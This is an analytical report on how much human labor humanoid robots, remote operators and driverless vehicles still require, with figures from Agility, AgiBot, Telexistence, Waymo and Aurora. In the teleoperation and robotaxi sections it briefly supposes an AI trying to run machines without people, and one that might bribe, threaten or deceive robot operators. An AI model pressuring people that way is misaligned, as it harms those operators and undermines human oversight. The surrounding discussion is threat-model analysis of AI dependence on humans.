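Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Another article in The Robot Report refers to "commitments across nine customer facilities", so robots may not be running at all nine. Dividing Agility's total sales since the start of 2024 by those hours gives about $35 an hour, which is close to what a person might cost. But the cost of goods sold comes to about $136 an hour. The hours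 and the accounts may not cover exactly the same period, but Agility was clearly losing money on the work even before paying for research.

The fleets of Agility's Digit robots are tiny. Nexithon Technologies lists three at the logistics company GXO and three being brought into service at Toyota's Canadian operation as of April. The parts maker Schaeffler says it has three in its American plants, whereas Agility's slides list eight. Agility plans to rent out its next model, Digit 5, for $8,500 a month. At that rate, its sales in the first half of 2026 would have covered six months' rent for only three or four robots. Customers were probably paying much less for the current model, or were using some of the robots for free or for only part of the period.

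GXO provides the strongest evidence of useful work. It began testing Agility's humanoid robot, Digit, in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). At GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit takes totes from mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. GXO itself confirms that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there.

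Neither company has published how many hours the robots took to move 100,000 totes. Each robot would have averaged 50 totes an hour if they worked 2,000 hours between them, but only about 17 if they worked 6,000. Their recent pace can't be calculated from the total either, because Digit won an award for moving 100,000 totes in 2025 and GXO was still giving the same figure in October 2026.

That month GXO ordered Digits for two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said the company had not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expected to wait a couple of years for one, so the repeat order does not mean the robots are already saving it money. GXO seems to be paying partly to learn how to use them.

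Whether Digit 5 would cost less than a human worker depends on how fast it works and how much help it needs. Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026) reports that Agility's cofounder, Jonathan Hurst, told Ars Technica the company wanted to charge about as much as human labor costs. The planned rent is $102,000 a year, or $25.50 an hour for a robot that works 4,000 hours. That is competitive with a worker who costs $30 an hour if the robot keeps up with a person and needs no help. At half a person's pace, the work a person does in an hour would cost $51. The customer also pays a deployment fee of about $25,000.

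### Orders and letters of intent

Agility also reports more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5. Nexithon Technologies describes the orders as a single three-year rental contract for 1,000 robots. The customer is a related party, meaning it has other ties to Agility, and it receives warrants (rights to buy Agility shares) that take effect as it deploys the robots. The warrants work somewhat like a discount, so the contract is weaker evidence of demand than an ordinary order.

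The robots also have to meet agreed milestones and specifications. Agility has built only about ten Digit 5s and plans to deliver the first to customers in the first half of 2027. It hopes to deploy around 800 that year.

GXO's agreement with Apptronik, a Texas company, is even less certain. News reports describe a plan for up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years, but none of them are at work yet. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the companies will start with trials in 2027, and the full number depends on meeting safety and productivity targets. The first deployment is expected in late 2027.

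GXO also has a contract with a third maker, Reflex Robotics. GXO has good reason to try several robots before committing itself, but the makers may be competing for some of the same jobs, so adding up their announcements could count those jobs more than once.

### AgiBot on a tablet line

In June 2026 AgiBot broadcast its robots working for six days at a factory in Nanchang, China, where Longcheer Technology makes tablets. The G2 robots have two arms and a wheeled base. They loaded tablets into testing equipment and separated those that passed from those that failed. AgiBot (2026) reported more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 completed tasks and a success rate of 99.99%, while the line produced 17,625 units.

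These numbers are consistent. The line produced about 275 tablets an hour, and the robots did between three and four tasks per tablet. A 99.99% success rate implies six or seven failures in total. The robots were far more reliable than Figure's robot was in unfamiliar homes, probably mainly because the factory repeatedly brings the same tablet to the same place.

AgiBot's account of the broadcast omits the number of robots, which is needed to calculate each one's output. An official at Longcheer mentioned four, according to Leikeji. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes eight, apparently on the same line. Each robot would have completed a task every 14 seconds if there were four, or every 28 seconds if there were eight. Particle News' *agibot sets 2026 deployment year one* gives the company's figure of 19 to 20 seconds per cycle, which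 would imply five or six robots.

Human operators also worked on the line during the broadcast. The broadcast is strong evidence that the robots are reliable at a repetitive task, but it doesn't show how much labor they saved, because AgiBot did not report how many people the inspection section needed before and after the robots arrived.

AgiBot planned to have 100 robots at Longcheer by the third quarter of 2026, and Longcheer's official spoke of eventually having nearly 1,000. In late October, 紫牛新闻's *机器人不仅能跳舞还能上班？* (2026) reported that G2s covered the line's entire quality inspection process, but gave no number of robots. It also reported that G2s load and unload chips at several companies that package and test them. The chip work is the closest of all these deployments to AI's own supply chain, so it would be especially useful to know how many robots do it and how many staff remain.

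Nearly 500 AgiBot robots work in a theme park run by Chimelong, a Chinese resort company, where they served about 10,000 visitors a day over the October holiday. Another 120 do security checks and patrols in the Guangzhou metro. Such jobs can be real and paid, but an AI trying to survive without people would have little use for them.

### Walker, Figure 02 and Optimus

There is good evidence that UBTECH sells its Walker robots, but much less public evidence of the work they do. Counterpoint Research finds that UBTECH's customers are mostly in car and electronics manufacturing. To judge how useful the robots are, an outsider would also need to know how many hours they work, how much they produce and how many people still work beside them.

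In November 2025, Figure reported that its Figure 02 robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours during a trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. That is about 72 parts an hour. The robots contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars, according to the company, but 1,250 hours is less than eight months of work for one full-time employee.

Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla's Optimus robots were not yet doing a meaningful amount of work in its factories. Tesla intends to use the robots itself before selling them, so revenue would be a poor measure of progress even if they became useful, and factory staffing records would be a much better one.

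### AgiBot's unit of robot work

Counting tasks is a poor way to compare deployments, because a task can be almost anything. A robot from PIABOT completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour factory trial, or about 285 an hour. According to a sponsored article in The Robot Report, six G2 robots in a Shanghai convenience store completed 1,730 tasks in 24 hours, or about 12 an hour each. The store's robots may have been slower, but they may also have had longer tasks or spent much of the night waiting for customers.

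AgiBot has proposed a unit that would avoid this problem. It introduced Worken, a blend of "work" and "token", on October 29, 2026, and AgiBot (2026) calls it a proposed framework. Koetsier (2026), in *World’s Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change How We Measure*, gives the definition, which is

W = N × t × r,

where N is the number of active robots, t is the hours each works autonomously and r is its output relative to a benchmark, such as a human worker. If 100 robots each work alone for ten hours a day at half a person's pace, they produce 500 Worken a day, equal to 500 hours of human work.

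Worken closely resembles the proposed national index of robot labor capacity and has the same advantage over shipment counts. AgiBot deserves some credit for promoting a measure on which it could look worse. But the formula does not subtract the time people spend helping the robots. If those 100 robots needed 0.3 hours of help for every hour they worked, people would spend 300 hours a day assisting them, and the net saving would be 200 hours instead of 500.

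Excluding the hours when someone controls a robot remotely solves only part of this problem. O'Shei (2026) warns in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments* that the hours a robot is switched on often include operator interventions, resets and pauses for overheating that the total doesn't show. O'Shei also expects disputes over the human performance that robots are compared with. People can handle a misplaced bin or unfamiliar packaging without setup, so a robot may match them on a narrowly defined task but fall far behind over a whole shift.

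The benchmark makes even less sense outside factories. Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026) lists four places where AgiBot is trying out Worken: Longcheer's production lines, a historic shopping area, the Chimelong resort and Shangri-La hotels. It is hard to say how many human hours a robot replaces by greeting tourists, especially if they come to see the robot. Worken could be evidence of reduced dependence only if AgiBot published it separately for each type of work, along with the hours people spend helping the robots.

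### Numbers that are hard to fake

Audited revenue per robot is hard to inflate when the customers have no other ties to the maker. It is most informative for rented robots, because a dissatisfied customer can stop paying. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), well over a thousand times Agility's. But a company that sells robots gets the same revenue whether they work every day or sit unused.

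Productive hours would distinguish paid work from demonstrations, if the customer recorded them along with all the human help the robots needed. Nexithon Technologies found that no company publishes hours per robot, totes per robot per hour, uptime or the share of tasks that need a person. Makers surely have much of this data, since Agility's fleet software tracks uptime and the time between failures.

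Renewals are stronger evidence of real work than first orders because the customer already knows how well the robots perform. The evidence is strongest when the customer pays full price and receives no subsidy or shares. Even then, a company may renew for reasons other than savings, as GXO's repeat order suggests.

Jobs removed would be the most direct measure of dependence, but layoff announcements would track them poorly. Employment can rise while the labor needed per unit falls, and companies also lay people off for reasons unrelated to robots. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the human hours behind each tote or tablet, including those of supervisors and repair technicians, before the robots arrived and a year later. Longcheer could do this for its inspection section with little more than its shift rosters and production totals.

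## How much robot autonomy is really remote human control?

People who steer a factory's robots from another city would not appear on its shift rosters. Such teleoperation lets companies stage demonstrations that look autonomous, but it also keeps nearly autonomous robots working when they get stuck. These uses imply very different degrees of dependence on people, so it matters what kind of help operators give and how much of their time it takes.

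### Four kinds of help

| Kind of help | What the person does | What would happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Moves the robot's arms and hands, often with a virtual-reality headset and controllers | The robot would stop at once |
| Step-by-step guidance | Chooses each action and leaves the movement to software | The robot would stop after the current step |
| Answers to requests | Solves a problem when the robot signals that it is stuck | The robot would work until its next problem |
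| Physical rescue | Lifts, moves, resets or repairs the robot on site | The robot would work until it next fell, jammed or broke |

A company can truthfully deny controlling a robot's movements while giving it the other three kinds of help. Among warehouse robots, for example, Vulcan needs people to answer its requests, and Stretch needs physical help. Rivière and Denain describe a cleaning robot from Loki Robotics that worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months. Loki acknowledged that many unusual situations required teleoperation, but there is little public data on how often this happened.

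Physical help is easy to overlook. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, a researcher's account of a year in a robotics laboratory, describes a race that a humanoid finished with four engineers around it. Two held a frame in case the robot fell and two steered it, but the camera operator filmed only the robot. In the laboratory, repairs often took several people a few days to two weeks.

### Teaching a robot or doing its job

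Much teleoperation is done to produce training data. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train robots. If the robots later pour it on their own, they no longer depend on Flores.

Teleoperation is part of the service when a customer's job would not get done without the operator. The same work can also produce training data. Telexistence, a Tokyo company whose robots restock convenience stores, announced in June 2025 that it was sending data from its operators' interventions to Physical Intelligence in order to automate those interventions, according to Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*.

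A count of operators could therefore be misleading, because companies might hire thousands more people to record demonstrations while each working robot needed less help. Companies do have some reason to look for other sources of data. The Robot Report notes that operators can't feel what they touch or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robots learn to do the same. 1X says its home robot, NEO, can now collect its own training data, according to AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*.

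### How many robots can one person help?

The supervision ratio is

s = f × t,

where f is the number of interventions per hour of robot work and t is the average length of an intervention in hours. Four interventions an hour at three minutes each give 4 × 0.05, or 0.2 of a person per robot. If one person looks after 50 robots, each robot can have no more than 1.2 minutes of help an hour, and even that would keep the person busy every minute of the shift.

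A robot under constant direct control needs at least one operator. The humanoid maker Foundation rejects that approach because a robot working three shifts could need three operators, according to Sacra's *Human Intervention Powers Humanoid Autonomy*. Foundation wants its robots to work alone most of the time, with a person stepping in only when something unusual happens.

Companies need spare staff even then, because several robots can get stuck at once. Suppose each of ten robots needs help for six minutes an hour, at random moments. On average, that is exactly enough work for one person. But the chance that at least two robots need help at any given moment is

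1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%.

Three operators would be enough about 99% of the time. A hundred such robots would need only about 17 operators, because some robots need help while others don't. Large control rooms therefore need fewer people per robot, unless a single cause, such as a network fault or a new package design, means the whole fleet needs help at once.

### Sixty operators in Manila

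Around 60 people in Manila monitor Telexistence's robots day and night in over 300 Tokyo stores, according to a Rest of World report excerpted by Human Progress. When a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a headset and helps the robot recover it. Holistic News reports that one operator supervises up to 50 robots, with about 50 interventions per eight-hour shift, each lasting up to five minutes.

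If those 50 interventions are spread over one operator's 50 robots, each robot needs help about once every eight hours, and the supervision ratio is at most 0.01. Staffing suggests a higher ratio, about 0.05. Sixty people working 40 hours each provide 2,400 hours a week, while 300 robots running continuously work 50,400. Operators' idle time probably explains part of the gap, since 50 five-minute interventions would fill only about half a shift.

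Holistic News also reports that the robots work autonomously 96% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. If robots needed help 4% of the time, 50 of them would keep two operators busy. If they instead failed on 4% of items, then at one failure every eight hours, each robot would handle only 25 items in that time. An autonomy percentage is of little use unless the company explains what it is a percentage of.

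Even a ratio of 0.05 can be high if the robots don't do much. When Telexistence began the rollout, it said each robot could replace one to three hours of human work per store per day, according to the South China Morning Post. Across 300 stores, that is 2,100 to 6,300 hours a week. If operators work 2,400 hours a week, the robots could be doing anything from adding 300 hours of human work a week to saving 3,900. This estimate is rough because the robots may do more now than they did then, and the operators may not all work full time.

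The arrangement could save money in either case. Operators earn roughly $250 to $315 a month, according to Outsource Accelerator, or less than $2 an hour for full-time work. In the illustrative example with one supervisor for every two robots, robots cost $56 to do an hour of a person's work when supervisors earned $30 an hour. If supervisors earn $2 an hour, that cost falls to about $21. An employer would then save money by replacing a worker who earns $30 an hour, although replacing 100 workers would still take 125 supervisors.

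Robots can therefore become as cheap as human workers because their remote operators earn low wages, even if AI depends on human labor as much as before. Interact Analysis expects teleoperated humanoids to reach real commercial use first in dangerous work and where labor costs differ greatly between regions, according to Food Logistics' *Humanoid Robot Production Surges in 2025, but Commercial Deployments Remain Limited*. Any claim that robots have become cheaper than people in such places would need to include the operators' hours as well as their wages.

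### What companies disclose

At Tesla's robotaxi event in Los Angeles in October 2024, remote operators helped Optimus robots serve drinks and dance. Longport's *Behind every robot, there is a human operator* calls remote control an "open secret" of robot demonstrations and gives this event as an example. Longport, a Just Tech researcher, also saw a speaker at a technology conference ask a humanoid robot for a hug. The robot hugged the speaker while an operator out of the audience's sight controlled its every movement.

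Robot makers' videos often don't make clear whether a person is controlling the robot, either. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) tried to check ten videos from six companies in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labeled autonomous, and one from AgiBot was partly labeled. Five from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH had no label, and the last, from 1X, could not be checked. A missing label doesn't prove that a person was controlling the robot, but none of the nine videos that could be checked acknowledged an operator.

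1X has been more open about NEO, its $20,000 robot. When the Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). The person controlling it identified themselves as "a remote operator in a different room". 1X's launch video labeled the two scenes in which NEO worked autonomously, opening a door and putting away dishes. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot works autonomously by default, and buyers can schedule a company expert to guide it through chores it hasn't learned.

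Buyers still can't tell how much of the housework remote operators will do. According to OODAloop, 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that the company planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, so it could soon publish a meaningful figure for hours of expert help per robot. 1X also has a strong reason to disclose its operators' role, because they can see inside people's homes. Factory owners have less reason to tell the public when people are controlling their robots.

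### How to find a hidden operator

Poor disclosure elsewhere makes honest demonstrations harder to believe. In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its humanoids sorting packages. The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) reports that they had sorted 101,391 packages after 81 hours. That is one every 2.9 seconds, about as fast as a person and far faster than in Figure's earlier one-hour demonstration. Many viewers suspected teleoperation, partly because of the robots' hand gestures. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, denied it in The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026). He said that the robots lift their left hands out of the way when they turn for packages, and that all the software ran on board.

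Uncut footage rules out selective editing, but a person could still be controlling the robots remotely. Eighty-one hours is about ten shifts, which a small team could cover. Disconnecting the robots from the network on camera would have been much stronger evidence. Robots that run their software on board should pass that test easily. The testers would also need to block local radio links, since an operator could be in the next room. A robot that failed might still be autonomous, because some robots rely on AI running in a distant data center.

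The test also has to last long enough to catch occasional help. If a robot needs help at random moments, once every eight hours on average, it has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of finishing an eight-hour test without help. Over 24 hours, the chance falls to 5% (e⁻³).

Testers should count mistakes as well as interventions, since a company can avoid interventions by leaving mistakes uncorrected. Figure reported no failures in the first 24 hours of its livestream. According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Ohio State University, was impressed by the length of the run but pointed to packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt. In a real warehouse, somebody would have to fix those mistakes.

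Job advertisements can reveal operators that a demonstration leaves out. entropytown (2025) found that 1X was recruiting a "Robot Operator" to run robots "in customer homes" as the technology scaled up. That wording suggests the job involves more than recording training data, which is all many operators do. An advertisement can't show how often a robot needs help, but a company that hires operators as fast as it ships robots is probably not reducing the number of operators per robot.

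Intervention logs would be the best evidence. Each entry should give the robot, the kind of help, the start and end times, and whether the robot requested help or a person stepped in unprompted. Regulators could require makers to label every promotional video as autonomous, remotely operated or mixed, and to report hours of human help per hour of operation for robots in paid use. Auditors could then check the logs against payroll and network traffic. Labels alone would be easier to enforce, but they wouldn't distinguish a robot that needs help once a day from one that needs it every minute.

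### Does a remote worker still count?

With teleoperation, the person Lee expected to find at a mine in Chile could be in Manila instead. The work still depends on a human, and it can stop soon after that human becomes unavailable. If Telexistence's robots need help about once every eight hours, and each unanswered request stops a robot, only about 15 of 300 would still be working a day after the operators stopped responding.

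Remote control changes how much protection AI's dependence on human labor gives people. An AI trying to keep its machines running would find 60 operators in one building easier to bribe, threaten or deceive than shop workers all over Tokyo, especially because the operators see only what the cameras show them. But those 60 people could also halt hundreds of robots by taking off their headsets, though fewer people will have that power as robots need less help.

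Operators contribute mostly judgment, along with the control of movement that robot software lacks. An opinion article in The Robot Report proposes fleets of openly teleoperated humanoids in homes, hotels and care facilities, with operators providing "the brains" and robots the body. Such fleets would increase the number of working robots but leave AI almost as dependent on people as before. They would also show that the robots' bodies could do the work.

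AI could eventually take over from the operators without any change to the robots, because operators already work entirely through cameras and digital commands. Anthropic found that earlier language models destroyed most of the value of the robot software they supervised, while the best newer ones preserve most of it. This suggests that even the best models are not yet good enough to replace a human supervisor.

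If a language model replaced the person who answers a robot's requests for help, the robot would need less human labor, but its intervention rate would stay the same. Logs should therefore record whether a person or a machine answered each request. They should also list physical interventions separately, because replacing the person who lifts a fallen robot or repairs its arm requires another capable machine on site.

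## Have driverless vehicles taken people out of transport?

Robotaxis (self-driving taxis) need remote help only occasionally, but people still clean, charge, repair and sometimes rescue them. They are the longest public test of removing people from a physical job, dating back to 2009, when Google began developing self-driving cars. By autumn 2026, three of the largest operators had about 8,500 robotaxis between them. Driverless trucks are several years behind.

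### Fleets, miles and rides

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). Its cars drive 50 million autonomous miles each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The Chinese technology company Baidu runs a rival service, Apollo Go, and 杨 summarized its latest results in *百度Q3财报* (2026). Two other Chinese operators, Pony AI and WeRide, publish their fleet sizes. Pony AI's is in its quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and WeRide's is in Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高* (2026).

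| Operator | Fleet | Autonomous distance per quarter | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 (October 2026) | about 50 million miles | 15 US metropolitan areas |
| Apollo Go | – | about 21 million miles | 30 cities |
| Pony AI | 2,768 (September 2026) | – | 20 cities targeted by the end of 2026 |
| WeRide | over 1,800 (July 2026) | – | over 60 cities |

City counts are a poor way to compare the companies, because they can include places where a company is only testing. Apollo Go, for example, is still running road tests in London.

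The best ride data come from California, where Waymo has to report to the state. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*), so each car gave at most about 24 rides a day on average. If the rest of the fleet were equally busy, Waymo would be giving nearly three million rides a month nationwide.

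Waymo's 200 million miles are a lot of driving for robots but a tiny part of transport. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, about 16,000 times as many.

### Which miles count?

"Autonomous" miles can include miles with a paid safety driver at the wheel. Apollo Go had driven over 350 million autonomous kilometers by the second quarter of 2026, but only about 240 million were fully driverless, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). On the other 31%, Apollo Go was testing its software but not saving any labor.

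Disengagement reports are even more misleading. A disengagement happens when a safety driver takes over or the software hands back control, and California has long required companies to report them. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles in the city and every 20,000 miles on quiet freeways. If it drives half its miles on each, it averages about 1,900 miles per disengagement. If it drives 90% of its miles on freeways, the average rises to about 6,900 with the same software. Cautious safety drivers also take over more often than relaxed ones. Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody is left to take over, so the measure stops working when the car starts to replace a human driver.

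Driverless miles are better evidence, but many of them serve no passenger. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider, up from 41.1% in the second. Its cars drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides. Taxis with human drivers also travel empty between fares, so some empty miles are unavoidable. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, or sent cars to prepare new areas.

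Requests for remote help per mile are closer to a measure of dependence. Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times that quarter, or about once every 206 miles. The rate was the same in the previous quarter, so requests grew as fast as miles driven. Because a larger share of the miles were driven without passengers, requests per passenger mile rose by about 13%. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the cars are needing less human help per passenger mile.

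These numbers don't show which roads the cars can use. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On November 11, California barred it from freeways. Three of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on another highway (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every market. It was the company's second freeway halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

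If a driverless fleet has to stop whenever it snows, the city still needs enough human drivers to take over, even if they are idle for most of the year. Waymo launched in Denver in September, so its first winter there will test its vehicles in snow.

### How many people does each car need?

California's figures show that Waymo's remote team received about 73 requests an hour from at least 2,100 cars, or less than one per car per day. The figures don't include staff numbers. As a rough estimate, if each request took three minutes, fewer than four people would be handling requests at a typical moment.

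Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were working at any given time, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, close to the one operator per 50 robots reported for Telexistence's shop robots. At about five employees per post, staffing all 70 posts around the clock would take roughly 350 people, or one for every nine cars. The assistants probably spend much of their time waiting, or answering requests that cars send while still driving.

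Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Stumpf points out in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the company will also need more remote operators. At February's ratio of operators to cars, it would need about 470 operators on duty at a time.

Remote assistance is only part of the work that remains. Depot workers plug the cars in and clean them, mechanics replace tires and damaged sensors, and recovery crews fetch cars that cannot move. A conventional taxi that spends 16 hours a day on the road needs 16 hours of a driver's time. Waymo's February figures imply that each of its cars needs about 34 minutes of paid remote assistance per day. Depot work might add 45 minutes and repairs an average of 15, though both numbers are guesses. The total would then be just over an hour and a half, about 90% less than the driver's 16 hours. Replacing every remote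 assistant with AI would raise that reduction only to 94%, because the rest of the work is physical.

A low number of staff per car can also mean that a company employs too few people. In a wrongful termination lawsuit, Javier Medrano, who used to manage operations for Tesla's autonomous vehicle testing program, alleges that the company severely understaffed its robotaxis in Houston (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). The allegation is unproven, but auditors should check whether staff numbers fell because the cars needed less help or because the company left requests for help waiting.

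### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

Average staffing is also a poor guide to how a fleet performs on its worst day. On the evening of March 31, 2026, about a hundred Apollo Go cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. The police initially blamed a system fault. One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The system hung up each time another passenger pressed the emergency button, and that passenger called customer service more than 20 times before getting through, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

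Nobody was hurt, but Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service, its largest in China. The service resumed about four months later in a few outlying districts. China also stopped issuing robotaxi permits for several months.

If a city's fleet normally needs one roadside rescue an hour, a hundred rescues at once is about four days' work. So an operator must either keep crews in reserve, like the minimum crew at a power plant, or accept that its cars will sometimes block the streets.

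Power cuts can cause similar failures. When one knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped where they were. An industry analyst quoted by FintecDaily described this as a deliberate safety response. Stopping is reasonable while people are around to clear the road, but it would be much less helpful to an AI trying to manage without people, because the AI would most need vehicles to carry repair machines and spare parts during a grid failure.

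### Trucks

Freight matters more to AI's supply chain than taxis do, but it has been slower to automate. Aurora, the leading American company, began hauling loads between Dallas and Houston with no one in the cab in May 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks. The software still did the driving, but an observer's time costs about as much as a driver's. Companies should therefore report miles with an observer separately from miles with an empty cab.

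By June 2026 Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026), about as far as four long-haul drivers travel in a year. Aurora launched its second generation of trucks in July, and its manufacturing partner, Roush, aimed to be building 1,000 of them a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026).

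Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the same date and expects them to bring in about $80 million a year. CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports that the company aims to charge at least $2 a mile for a complete service. At $2 a mile, the trucks would have to drive 40 million miles a year to earn that much, about 90 times the total Aurora's driverless trucks had reached by June. Each truck would cover 200,000 miles a year, roughly twice as many as a human driver, who has to stop and sleep.

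Revenue can overstate how much of the business is driverless. Aurora took in about $2 million in the second quarter. At $2 a mile, that would be a million miles, more than twice its total of 440,000 driverless miles. Some of the money therefore probably came from trucks with drivers or from other services. The company lost $270 million in the same quarter.

The largest planned deployment is at Hirschbach Motor Lines, which intends to add 500 Aurora trucks to its fleet in 2027 and 2028, though the agreement is only a memorandum of understanding. Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026), and Pony AI has started producing driverless light trucks for city deliveries.

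The best overall measure would be the share of freight ton-miles (tons carried multiplied by miles traveled) hauled by trucks with nobody in the cab. It would count a long-haul truck more than a delivery van and ignore trucks that run empty. Even Aurora's planned fleet would carry very little of the total. If 200 trucks each hauled two 20-ton loads a day, they would carry 8,000 tons. American trucks carry over 30 million tons a day, so this would be less than one ton in 3,000. The fleet's share of ton-miles would be higher because Aurora works on long routes.

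The work at either end of the trip also remains when a truck has no driver. Drivers often refuel, inspect the truck and secure the load, and they put out warning signs when it breaks down. Lee expects companies to keep pairing self-driving trucks with people who unload them. A box-unloading robot like Stretch still needs an employee nearby.

Driverless vehicles arrived much earlier on sites where the owner controls the ground. Container terminals in Rotterdam have used them since 1993, and warehouses and mines use them too. Pony AI is now deploying trucks at Mawan, a port area in Shenzhen. Operators can keep pedestrians out of these sites and mark every route, but people still do much of the work around the vehicles. At most ports, dockworkers fasten containers to the ships by hand.

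### A slow start, then fast growth?

Early promises about self-driving cars were far too optimistic. In 2012 Google's cofounder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo began charging passengers around Phoenix in 2018, mostly with safety drivers aboard, and opened a fully driverless service to the public there in October 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

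Driverless trucks also disappointed investors. Paxton calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed startups and research projects. Pony AI's chief executive told staff in 2022 that the company's main goal was to stay alive, and its robotaxi revenue fell from $9.0 million that year to $7.3 million in 2024.

Lee concludes from this history that physical automation is slow even when the technology works, because companies have to build factories and win approval from regulators. Cotra thinks software was the main obstacle for driverless cars, as it is for humanoid robots. If she is right, the number of driverless cars should have grown quickly once their software became reliable enough.

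Waymo's fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 4,000 in October 2026, doubling roughly every year. Pony AI earned about $18 million from robotaxis in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice its total for all of 2024. If Waymo's fleet kept doubling every year, it would reach a million cars in about 2034, fourteen years after its driverless service opened to the public. That falls within the 10 to 20 years Lee expects between a working humanoid prototype and mass deployment, although Lee was referring to at least 100 million robots.

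Waymo's plan to reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 would require doubling its fleet every six months. At that rate, it would have a million cars in about four years. But there may not be enough demand for the plan to succeed. Waymo's rides in California grew by only 50% in a year, and the extra miles its cars drove in the third quarter were mostly without passengers. Pony AI's growth also somewhat overstates demand, because part of it came from selling vehicles to partners who still have to find passengers. But its income from fares nearly quintupled in a year, which is hard to explain unless people took many more rides.

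Regulation has slowed the companies less than one would expect from Lee's argument. The first freeway halt in California lasted a little over two months, the suspension in Wuhan lasted about four, and the freeze on Chinese permits ended in July. Together, these delays would still fit within the couple of years that Cotra allows for such obstacles. Making the cars reliable took far longer. Waymo launched a public driverless service eleven years after starting the project, and six years later its cars were still driving into construction zones.

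How far this applies to robots depends on whether better AI can shorten the long first stage. Waymo did most of its early work before general-purpose AI models existed, so a robot maker starting now might need much less time. A factory robot also doesn't have to be safe around pedestrians or at freeway speed. But driving involves none of the delicate contact that makes repair work hard for robots.

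Lee's prediction about leftover work has held up better than his prediction about speed. Six years after Waymo opened its driverless service, a larger fleet still requires more people to clean, charge and repair the cars. Operators would have to publish the hours that depot, repair and recovery crews work per thousand passenger miles for anyone to see whether those jobs are disappearing and whether robots are starting to take over the physical work.

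## Is less human labor going into each chip, megawatt-hour and ton of ore?

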